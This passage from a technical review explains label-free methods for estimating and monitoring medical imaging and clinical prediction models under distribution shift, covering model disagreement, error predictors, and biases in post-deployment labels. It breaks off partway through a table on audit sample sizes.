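In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) measured the error in these methods' estimates on medical images. They used three large chest X-ray collections, from Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health and a hospital in Spain. For each collection they trained separate networks to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They then estimated each network's performance on new images from its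 own collection and on images from the other two, and compared these estimates with the performance calculated from the labels.

They also extended ATC and DoC to the full confusion matrix by treating flagged and unflagged patients separately. In the ATC version, one threshold leaves a share of flagged validation cases above it equal to the validation PPV. Another does the same for the unflagged cases and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. Applying the two thresholds to the target patients gives estimates of PPV and NPV there, and then

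- true positives = number flagged × PPV, and the other flagged patients are false positives
- true negatives = number unflagged × NPV, and the other unflagged patients are false negatives

The DoC version corrects the average confidence of the two groups separately in the same way.

Averaged over all five methods, the error in estimated accuracy was about 0.007 on a network's own collection and 0.05 on the others. In other words, a typical estimate missed by less than one percentage point at home and by five elsewhere. Other measures were harder to estimate:

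| Method | Accuracy, own collection | Accuracy, other collections | Sensitivity, other collections | PPV, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.476 |
| ATC | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.236 |
| ATC, flagged and unflagged separately | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| DoC | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.146 | 0.192 |
| DoC, flagged and unflagged separately | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.188 | 0.155 |

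Even the best method's estimates of positive predictive value (PPV) were off by an average of 15 percentage points at other hospitals. A hospital could not rely on such an estimate to tell whether its PPV had fallen by ten points.

ATC and DoC made only tiny errors on a network's own collection because they set their corrections to reproduce the right answer on validation cases from the same population as the test cases. A developer who tests either estimator only on that collection will therefore learn little about how it will perform elsewhere. CBPE, which had no such correction here, missed PPV by 0.47 even on a network's own collection, because the networks' raw scores were already poorly calibrated there.

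Flühmann and colleagues did not measure how the three collections differ, so these results don't show which kind of shift caused the errors. To find out, they ran two experiments on the Stanford images, using the networks that detect fluid around the lungs.

One experiment added two white vertical bars to some images. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid and absent if not. In the other 20%, which the paper calls minority groups, the pattern was reversed. The experiment then used test sets with different shares of minority-group images. As that share rose, the network's performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not by enough, so they were too optimistic. When the share was lower than in the validation set, the estimates were too pessimistic.

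The paper calls this covariate shift. But when an X-ray is hard to read, the shift is also partly concept shift, because bars that once made fluid more likely can start to make it less likely.

In the other experiment, the team varied the share of patients with fluid, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. No method estimated every metric well. Standard ATC and DoC gave good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which prevalence shift leaves unchanged, but poor estimates of PPV and the F1 score. The methods based on the confusion matrix were worse on sensitivity and specificity and better on PPV and F1, though their errors there were still high. A hospital would need to know that prevalence had changed before it could decide which estimates to use, so Flühmann and colleagues recommend pairing the estimator with a method that identifies the kind of shift.

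### Recalibrating for a different mix of patients

A score can become miscalibrated just because the mix of patients changes. Suppose that half the patients with a score of 0.8 at the old hospital are under 65 and half are older, and that 90% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones are ill. Overall, 80% are ill, so the score is well calibrated. If the risk in each age group is the same at a new hospital, but three quarters of the patients with this score are older, only 75% of all patients with this score are ill.

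Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, designed probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) for this situation and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. Collect labelled cases from the source population and unlabelled cases from the target population, n_s and n_t of them.
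2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Let h(x) be its estimated probability that a case with inputs x came from the target population.
3. Give each source case the weight w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × h(x)/(1 − h(x)).
4. Using these weights, fit a function c that converts the model's score p into the observed rate of illness.
5. Apply CBPE to the target cases, with c(p) in place of p.

The estimated accuracy is then the average of one value per target patient, which is c(p) if the model flags the patient and 1 − c(p) if it does not. In the example, each older patient counts 1.5 times and each younger one 0.5 times, so c(0.8) = 0.75. Doctors still see the model's original flags, because the new probabilities are used only to estimate performance.

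Importance weighting can use the same weights, but it averages whether each prediction was right or wrong, while PAPE averages probabilities, which reduces some of the noise from heavily weighted patients.

The team tested PAPE on American census records, using 959 combinations of model, prediction task and state. They trained each model on 2015 data, set up the estimators with labelled 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. The table shows the average error of these estimates in units of the standard error, which is how much performance measured on 2,000 records typically varies by chance. For a model that is 80% accurate, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points.

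| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so PAPE had little room left to improve. It was the best method on all three measures, and its lead was widest when performance had changed a lot. CBPE was close behind because the team had first recalibrated its scores on the 2016 data. A method's rank on one kind of data is a poor guide to its rank on another. A modified version of ATC was the best method overall on chest X-rays, but here ATC was barely better than assuming no change when estimating accuracy, and worse than that assumption on the other two measures.

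PAPE assumes that p(y|x) has not changed. These tests suited that assumption because they kept each model in the state where it was trained and used data at most three years newer. In similar census data, Liu and colleagues found that changes in p(y|x) explained far less of one model's performance loss over seven years than of another's after a move from California to Puerto Rico. If p(y|x) changes so that only half of the older patients in the example are ill at the new hospital, 60% of the patients with a score of 0.8 are ill, but PAPE still gives 75%.

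The method also needs every kind of target patient to appear in the source data, and Białek and colleagues say it works best with few input variables. These limits make it hard to use on raw images, where the cases from two hospitals may barely overlap.

### When recalibration helps

Recalibration helps when the relationship it learns also holds in the target population. PAPE gets closer to this by reweighting patients, but many developers recalibrate on source data and leave it at that. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant T:

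log(p_new/(1 − p_new)) = log(p/(1 − p))/T.

A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 0.8, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.85.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a T chosen at Stanford would also work in Boston. Their two networks, each detecting a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, had been underconfident on the Stanford validation images, so the best T was between 0.75 and 0.82. The AUROC was 7 to 13 points lower in Boston. Applying the Stanford values there raised the average confidence of wrong predictions for both conditions in both networks, for example from 0.72 to 0.76 for fluid in one network. Calibration error hardly changed, and in that example it stayed at 0.181.

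Confidence on wrong answers rose partly because any T below 1 makes every prediction more confident, whether it is right or wrong. Calibration did not clearly improve to make up for this, which is the more informative result. The Stanford validation set had only 202 images, which is few for choosing T. The team also counted uncertain findings as positive at Stanford but left them out in Boston, which could itself have changed what a given probability meant.

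A single T can also hide differences between conditions. Networks trained mostly on common conditions tend to be overconfident when they predict a common one and underconfident when they predict a rare one. MOVAL, a tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fits a separate correction for each predicted class. It then combines several estimates, some based on other measures of confidence such as entropy, which depends on how the model spreads its probability over all the conditions, not just on the probability of the most likely one.

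The team trained a network on one collection of skin-lesion images and estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. Estimates from raw average confidence were off by 20.8 percentage points, those from ATC by 8.3 and those from MOVAL by 3.9. MOVAL's advantage over ATC may come as much from the choice of confidence measure as from its other features, because ATC's error fell to 4.9 points with a different confidence measure. The team also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and performance measure, and a hospital without labels could not check whether that choice suited its own patients.

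MOVAL can also estimate the quality of the outlines a model draws on scans. The Mayo Clinic's run counts did not reveal errors in such outlines. MOVAL's estimates of the F1 score, which here measures overlap with an expert's outline, were off by 3.4 points on two-dimensional heart images and 7.7 points on three-dimensional brain and prostate scans. PPV was again hard to estimate, with an average error of 24 points across three classification tasks, two of which used everyday images. Li and colleagues advise users to confirm PPV on a modest labelled sample if prevalence may have changed or the condition is very rare.

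The developers designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how a hospital acquires images, such as a new scanner or protocol. They say it works best when patients come from similar regions and demographic groups, patterns of disease are similar, and labels mean the same thing as before. A hospital in another country would often not meet the condition on patients, yet it may be the one that most needs an estimate. Li and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to changes in prevalence, but in an extreme test where only the two rarest of ten classes remained in the target data, fitting corrections by class reduced the average error in estimated accuracy only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

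If prevalence is known to be the only thing that has changed, there is a simple correction. At Hospital B, it uses the weights from black-box shift estimation, 0.4 for ill patients and 1.6 for healthy ones. The corrected probability is

p_new = 0.4p/(0.4p + 1.6(1 − p)).

For flagged patients, this correction changes 0.8 to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.32) = 0.5, which is the true PPV under prevalence shift. But if the real cause is covariate shift, 0.8 was already right and the correction makes it wrong. Hospital B's unlabelled data are consistent with both causes.

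The same problem arises for any recalibration, because calibration compares stated probabilities with patients' outcomes, and unlabelled data contain only the probabilities. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is at most the average calibration error of c(p) in the target population. A hospital would need to know which patients were ill to calculate that limit, and with those labels it could measure accuracy directly. This is another form of Garg and colleagues' impossibility result.

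Li and colleagues recommend a manual review or extra labelling if any of three warning signs appears, all of which can be detected without labels: the estimated performance falls below what the hospital will accept, different confidence measures give very different estimates, or the estimated prevalence is far from its old value. Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence of good performance than disagreement is of a problem, because they all come from the same network, and a learned shortcut that causes errors can also make every measure high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the predictions of a second model as a more independent check.

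## Using other models to find errors

When a model is confident but wrong, its own scores do not reveal the error, but a second model that gives a different answer might. Researchers have used additional models to compare answers, predict which answers are wrong, supply an outside opinion, and generate images that imitate those from a new hospital.

### What disagreement reveals

If two models must each answer "ill" or "healthy" and they disagree about a patient, exactly one of them is wrong. Nobody needs the diagnosis to know that. Over many patients,

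disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates and b is the share of patients that both get wrong.

Suppose two models each err on 5% of patients at their original hospital, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong about 0.25% of patients, so they disagree about 9.5%. At a new hospital, each errs on 20%. If their errors are still unrelated, both are wrong about 4% of patients and disagreement rises to 32%, which is a clear warning. But if both are wrong about the same 18% of patients, disagreement falls to 4%, less than half its original level, even though each model's error rate has quadrupled.

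The method therefore depends on the models making different mistakes, but they are likely to share some. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that companies may train different kinds of model on the same public data, or adapt the same foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), and that errors are likely to be correlated in either case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that if a second model learned from the same biased data, a change in the right answers affects both models equally, so the disagreement that monitoring relies on stays low.

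The best measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of them on multiple-choice tests. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or architecture, or if both were accurate. Replacing the checking model with a more accurate one can therefore make the check less independent.

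Some errors that models share can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives two language models a true statement and a false one that contradicts it. If both models accept both statements, both have made an error, whichever statement is false. How often this happens is a lower limit on how often both models accept a false statement, because it leaves out cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one. The corresponding upper limit is too loose to be much use. It was typically 71% to 94%, when the true rate was 2% to 33%.

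### Turning disagreement into an alarm

The simplest method trains two copies of a network separately and takes their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li and colleagues found that this estimate was off by an average of 14.9 percentage points, the worst result of the nine established methods they tested. Another method uses many networks and relies on agreement-on-the-line, a pattern that Baek and colleagues reported in 2022. When accuracy on new data rises linearly with accuracy on data like the training data, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow the same line, so an analyst can fit the line without labels from the new data.

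Later methods search for disagreement between models. Detectron (2023) trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model as often as possible on the new cases while still agreeing with it on the old ones. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that Detectron raises an alarm if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on data from the source population. A related 2023 method uses the difference between the disagreement rates on new and old cases, called the disagreement discrepancy, to estimate an upper limit on the deployed model's error.

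Detectron needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep, and it has to train critics during monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues designed disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M) to avoid both. It has three steps:

1. Train. The developer trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The deployed model's answer comes from averaging over that range.
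2. Calibrate. The developer draws a small random batch of home cases, which need no labels, and samples many alternative sets of answers from the range. For each set, the disagreement rate is the share of cases where the alternative answer differs from the model's. The developer records the highest rate, then repeats the process with many more batches.
3. Deploy. The hospital computes the highest disagreement rate in the same way for a batch of new cases. The monitor raises an alarm if this rate reaches the 1 − α quantile of the recorded ones, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

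Suppose α is 10% and each batch has 20 cases. If the highest disagreement was below 5 cases in 90% of the home batches, a new batch where it reaches 7 cases raises an alarm.

The team tested D3M on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals, used to detect cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan the tissue differently, and the model was known to do worse at the new hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. D3M's false-alarm rate on home data stayed below 10%.

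| Method | 10 new images | 20 new images | 50 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Tests on the model's output scores | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 11% | 59% | 59% |

D3M did less well on heart disease records from different hospitals. With 20 patients, it detected the drop in performance 25% of the time, compared with 57% for Detectron, and D3M's results varied widely between training runs.

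The team also trained a model to predict death within 14 days from hospital records made before 2018. Over the following years its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods (α was 5%). In another test, the team trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients from outside that age range. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the drop, including ones that only compare inputs. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore its low number of false alarms.

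The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes no concept shift, and it treats a shift as harmful if another model that is equally good on the home data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data. But the deployed model could be right. Nguyen and colleagues try to rule this out with a proof that requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on the home data and κ is the most that any group's share of patients can change. The patients on whom two models disagree are one such group, so their share cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition can never hold. An alarm therefore means that the home data are no longer enough to determine which answers are right, which is a reason to collect labels but not proof of harm.

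D3M is also closer to a confidence monitor than its name suggests. Alternative models that differ from the model only in the last layer tend to agree with it, so D3M softens the probabilities and draws each alternative answer at random from them. If the softened probability of the model's own answer is 0.9, the alternative answer differs from it 10% of the time. The expected disagreement rate is 1 minus the average softened confidence, so a confident error adds little to it.

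### Predicting the model's errors

A second model can also learn to predict where the first one makes errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained an error predictor on labelled cases from the original setting, for which they knew the size of the deployed model's errors. The predictor usually explained less than 30% of the variation in those errors, so they used it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest.

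This requires two thresholds, one that defines a large error and one for the predicted error at which a case is flagged. The team tested a grid of threshold pairs on labelled home cases held out of training. They kept only the pairs for which more than 80% of flagged cases had large errors. Of these, they chose the pair that flagged the greatest share of the large errors.

Suppose that 10% of home cases have large errors. The predictor flags 8% of all cases, made up of 7% with large errors and 1% without. At the new hospital it flags 15%. If false flags are still at most 1% of cases, at least 14% of the new cases have large errors, which is more than the 10% at home. The monitor's calculation is

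lower limit on large errors = share flagged so far − share falsely flagged at home − margin for chance.

It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the share of large errors at home, plus that share's margin and any tolerance the users have set. A more sensitive version compares the 14% with the 7% that the predictor caught at home.

The margins come from a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however many times someone checks it. An ordinary test repeated daily becomes more likely to have raised a false alarm the longer it runs, but this monitor limits the chance of ever raising one, even over years. The guarantee holds only if false flags do not become more common at the new hospital. They could become more common if, for example, the predictor had learned that the model struggles with patients over 80 and the new hospital had many such patients whom the model handled well. Amoukou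 and colleagues found that real data violated this assumption only slightly. The guarantee does not limit how many harmful shifts the monitor misses.

To test the monitor, the team trained a model for each American state to predict from 2014 census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 1%.

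An error predictor can use evidence besides the model's confidence. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes one for software that outlines structures in surgical images. The predictor combines the model's confidence with the outline's shape, its consistency over time and the quality of the image. According to the paper, such a monitor has limited value if it works only on the kinds of image fault in its training data. Images from a new hospital may well have other faults.

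### Asking an outside model

A model trained elsewhere, on other data, is less likely to repeat the deployed model's mistakes. Li and colleagues use a general-purpose image model called CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Their method, fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP), first rescales CLIP's probabilities so that they are about as confident as the deployed model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the deployed model matches the average:

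score = sum over all classes of (deployed model's probability × averaged probability).

Suppose the deployed model gives a patient a 0.95 probability of illness. If CLIP gives 0.8, the average is 0.88 and the score is 0.84. If CLIP gives 0.2, the average is 0.61 and the score is 0.60. Like average thresholded confidence (ATC), FRAP then estimates the error rate with a threshold set on home cases.

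Over 18 sets of shifted images, FRAP's estimates of the error rate were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best competing method and about 8.5 for ATC. Replacing CLIP with random numbers raised FRAP's average error to 8.1 points, so the information from CLIP accounted for a modest part of the result. Treating CLIP's answers as correct gave an average error of 10.3 points. The tests used everyday objects, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and a general model may have learned much less about X-rays.

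For medical images, a team can train specialised checkers instead. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this for a commercial product that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product, but its maker discloses neither its design nor its training data. The team trained five networks of different designs to do the same task, using 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition. They then compared the networks' answers with the product's on 2,919 scans from their own institution, Stanford:

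| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong 9% of the time when all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed, so disagreement identified scans that deserved a closer look. But the 138 unanimous errors were almost a quarter of the product's mistakes. The published counts imply that 117 of them were bleeds that the product and all five networks missed. Most of these bleeds were very faint, and Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

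Whether the warnings are worth the extra work depends on how common bleeding is. Of the scans the product marked as clear, the team would send a doctor only those on which all five networks disagreed. If 30% of patients had bleeding and doctors always corrected the errors, accuracy on these scans would rise by 3.4%, and needless reviews would come to 1.1%. If 5% had bleeding, the gain would be 0.4% and needless reviews 1.4%. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the ensemble's performance differed by gender, age and race.

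The team suggests tracking agreement over time to detect a decline in the product's performance, but has not tested this. Such a record would be hard to interpret, because agreement depended heavily on the size of the bleed. If a hospital began to see patients earlier, when their bleeds were smaller, agreement would probably fall. It could also fall if a new scanner made the five networks less accurate while the product still worked well.

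### Imitating the new hospital in advance

The methods so far need unlabelled cases from the new hospital. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead altered labelled images from the original hospital to look as though they came from elsewhere. They trained a generative model on X-rays and records of each patient's sex and the make of the scanner. To imitate another scanner, the generative model encodes an X-ray, changes the recorded make and rebuilds the image, keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. The original diagnosis should still apply, so the team can measure a classifier's performance on the altered images.

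They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from one make of scanner and tested them on images from another, in both directions. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across alert thresholds. Across 18 networks, the change in performance on altered images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real images from the other scanner. Sharpening the images, the best of the simple edits, gave a correlation of 0.30.

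The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the test ranks individual networks. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, so a test that predicts only whether performance fell or rose in each direction will show a high correlation. A rank-based measure was lower, at 0.49, though still well above the 0.13 for sharpening. For mammograms, where the networks graded breast density, the correlation was 0.69, and the altered images made the fall in performance look smaller than it was.

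The test conditions were also favourable. The generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, so a hospital would need such images to use the method, though not their diagnoses. The team had also matched the real images to the home images so that each medical condition was equally common in both sets, removing any prevalence shift. Stammel and colleagues therefore present the method as a test of specific, known changes, not a prediction of performance at any new site.

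A hospital choosing between several models has an easier task because it only has to rank them. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) adapted six foundation models to detect pneumonia, five built for medical images and one general-purpose, and ranked them. They grouped unlabelled X-rays from a Spanish collection by each model's score. For each group, they trained one small classifier as if all the patients were ill and another as if all were healthy, then tested both on labelled home cases. If one classifier does much better than the other, the group probably contains mostly ill or mostly healthy patients, which suggests that the model separates the two well.

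The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking for all three home collections, which with six models means that two adjacent models were swapped. Ranking the models by their AUROC on the home collection was more accurate for one collection, less accurate for another and equally accurate for the third. Neither ranking shows whether the best model is good enough to use.

### When every model has learned the same shortcut

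Suppose Hospital A's portable X-ray machine leaves a small mark on each image, and staff use it mainly for very ill patients. Every model trained there has learned to treat the mark as a sign of illness. Hospital B uses the same type of machine equally often, but for patients who are far from the X-ray room, however ill they are. At Hospital B, the models flag many healthy patients and miss many ill ones, while the number of marks and the number of flags stay about the same. None of these studies compares all four approaches in such a case, but how each one works suggests how well it would do.

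D3M would probably miss the problem. Its alternative answers all come from the same network, and if the mark makes that network confident, they will rarely differ from the model's. A method that trains new critics, such as Detectron, has a better chance of catching it. A critic that relied on the lungs could agree with the model at Hospital A, where the mark and the disease usually occur together, and disagree with it at Hospital B. But training would have to produce such a critic, and the deployed model's own training led it to rely on the mark instead.

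An error predictor needs examples of the shortcut failing. If Hospital A had some healthy patients with the mark, the deployed model will have misjudged them, and the predictor can learn to flag similar patients. If the mark had coincided perfectly with illness there, the predictor would have had no such errors to learn from. Amoukou and colleagues tested something close to the first case with photographs of celebrities. Their network did badly on blond men because of a misleading association in its training data, and the monitor raised an alarm when the team began to feed the network more pictures of blond men.

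An outside model helps if it was trained on images without the shortcut. In the FRAP example, CLIP's disagreement lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.60 even though the deployed model was 95% confident. A specialised medical model may have learned more about lungs but be less independent of the deployed model. Larrea and colleagues note that the training data of the medical models they compared includes large public X-ray collections from Stanford, Boston and the US National Institutes of Health, and developers often use the same collections to train ordinary networks. This overlap may be impossible to check in a closed product. Fang and colleagues, for example, could not find out whether the bleeding detector had been trained on the same competition scans as their five networks.

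Stress testing works even when the models agree, because it scores each one against known diagnoses. If someone added the mark to X-rays of healthy patients at Hospital A, every model would raise more false alarms. But someone must first suspect that the mark affects the models. A generative model that can change only the scanner's make and the patient's sex would leave the mark in place if both hospitals used the same scanner. Labelling a random sample of Hospital B's X-rays would expose the errors even if nobody had noticed the mark.

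## Labels after deployment: how they mislead and how many are needed

A random sample of labelled cases can expose errors that every model shares, but only if the labels are right and there are enough of them. The labels a hospital collects during ordinary care may not be good enough, because they depend on how long an outcome takes to appear, which patients doctors test, what the doctors write down and what they do after an alert.

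### Late and selective labels

A label can come too late to be useful. In *Safe AI for health and beyond*, Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues (2023) built models that predict five-year survival in patients with breast cancer. They cite evidence that a medical model's performance can deteriorate within a year of deployment. At that rate, a survival model could be out of date four years before its first patients reach the five-year mark. Early labels are also a biased sample. A year after diagnosis, the only known outcomes are deaths, so an audit of known outcomes would include no five-year survivors.

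Other labels exist only for some patients. Suppose Hospital A's model is meant to detect a cancer that only a biopsy can confirm. Doctors biopsy all 500 patients whom the model flags, and 400 of them have the cancer. They also biopsy a random 50 of the 500 patients whom it does not flag, and find about 10 of the 100 cancers it missed. In the biopsy records, the model flagged 400 of 410 cancers, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.98, but the true figure is 0.8. Its specificity appears to be 40/140, or 0.29, although it is also 0.8 in reality.

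*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem, known as verification bias, to work on diagnostic tests from 1983. Counting each of the 50 unflagged patients ten times would correct the bias here, but only because the doctors in this example chose them for biopsy at random, whereas real doctors choose the unflagged patients who worry them most.

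A model that moves to a new hospital can have this problem and covariate shift at once. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, derived a correction for both. Each labelled patient from the old hospital gets the weight

p_t(x)/p_s(x) × 1/π(x),

where π(x) is the chance that a patient with inputs x received a label there. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and had a 50% chance of a label at the old one, each labelled patient of that kind counts 2 × 1/0.5 = 4 times. Because large weights make the result unstable, their full method first predicts the model's error for every patient at the new hospital and uses the weighted labels only to correct that prediction.

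The study tested the combined method on intensive-care records from American hospitals, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk of the outcome but were less likely to have a label. At the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital, the combined method had the least bias. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the model's error, and the overestimate grew as labelling became more selective. The combined method's advantage in overall accuracy was less clear, because at some hospitals one of the simpler methods estimated the error equally well.

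The methods disagreed again on real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart failure, correcting for selective labels alone gave a much lower error estimate at two hospitals than the combined method did. The true error there is unknown because the untested patients have no results.

The correction assumes that the recorded inputs account for doctors' choices about whom to test, and that p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals. The second assumption is often false for tabular records. When Ulichney and Coston violated either assumption in simulations, every method they tried became biased.

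### Proxy labels

Many audits use a substitute for the patient's true condition, such as a billing code or a radiologist's written report. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured how much the choice of label matters. Two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two separately labelled the written reports without seeing the images.

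Across 12 findings, the reports were negative for 59% of the findings that the radiologists marked on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings present in the reports. The two kinds of label could differ even when annotators agreed with each other. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the two readers of the reports agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa between reports and images was only 0.22.

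The models' measured performance depended on the type of label. For consolidation, the average AUROC was 0.77 with image labels and 0.71 with report labels, and the model that ranked first with image labels ranked 13th with report labels. A hospital that validated a model against one type of label and audited it against the other could therefore record a fall of 0.06 in AUROC even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. Kopanitsa recorded a fall of about the same size in a real imaging model over its whole follow-up.

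Neither kind of label is simply the correct one. A radiologist who writes a report knows why the patient came in, which helps distinguish an infection from other causes of a white patch. Image labels are a better test of what a model can see, and report labels are a better test of whether it agrees with the clinical reading. Report labels also depend on which section of the report is used. In a second set of X-rays, from Boston, Fytas and colleagues labelled the findings section and the concluding impression of each report separately, and the average agreement between the two was 0.31.

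### Labels that the model has changed

A model that works well can appear inaccurate when people act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays out of the dangerous range, and the warning counts as a false alarm.

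Suppose Hospital A's model predicts an illness that has yet to develop, and that treatment after an alert prevents half the cases. Of the 400 flagged patients who would have fallen ill, 200 now stay well. The hospital records 200 true positives among 500 flags, so the positive predictive value (PPV) appears to have dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, and sensitivity from 0.8 to 200/300, or 0.67. An audit based on these records could lead the hospital to withdraw a model that is preventing 200 illnesses.

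The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more willing to readmit emergency patients whom a model has marked as likely to return, which makes the prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured performance after deployment while harming patients. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they were not treated. The paper also shows that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign of benefit.

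A test on old records avoids this bias, but *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that the alerts in such a test never happened, whereas a live alert changes what staff record afterwards. How staff handle alerts also affects measured performance. When Tuttle and colleagues accounted for hospitals muting repeat alerts, the hour-by-hour AUROC of Epic's sepsis model fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

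One remedy is to audit only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that these are mostly low-risk patients, so their overall error rate or AUROC is misleading. Comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time can still work. Suppose that, among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 25% fell ill last year, fewer than predicted because doctors had treated the sickest. If 35% fall ill this year, the ten-point rise reflects a real change in risk as long as doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, rather than treating a different group because they have come to trust the model more.

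The other remedy is to decide some treatments at random, with known probabilities, and weight the patients accordingly. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated this for a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where the treatment was a follow-up appointment within five days. Randomising sped up detection when the model had got worse for patients who received the appointment, but slowed it when the model had got worse for those who did not. Monitoring the raw PPV and its counterpart for unflagged patients was the fastest method when the whole population had changed, partly because deployment itself had already lowered the PPV, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising follow-up appointments raises few concerns, but a hospital could hardly randomise antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

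### How many cases an audit needs

Even with perfect labels, an audit of a rare illness has to cover many patients. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of ill patients needed is about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/m².

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.8 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.05² ≈ 246 ill patients. Healthy patients don't count toward this estimate, so if 2% of patients are ill, an auditor who picks patients at random has to label about 246/0.02 = 12,300 of them. A margin of ten points would require only 62 ill patients, or about 3,100 patients in all.

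The auditor can do better by using the model's scores to decide whom to label. Suppose the hospital sees 100,000 patients a year, 2,000 of them ill, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The auditor divides patients into three groups and labels a random sample from each:

| Group | Patients | Ill | Labelled | Ill patients found, on average | Patients each one represents |
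|---|---|---|---|---|---|
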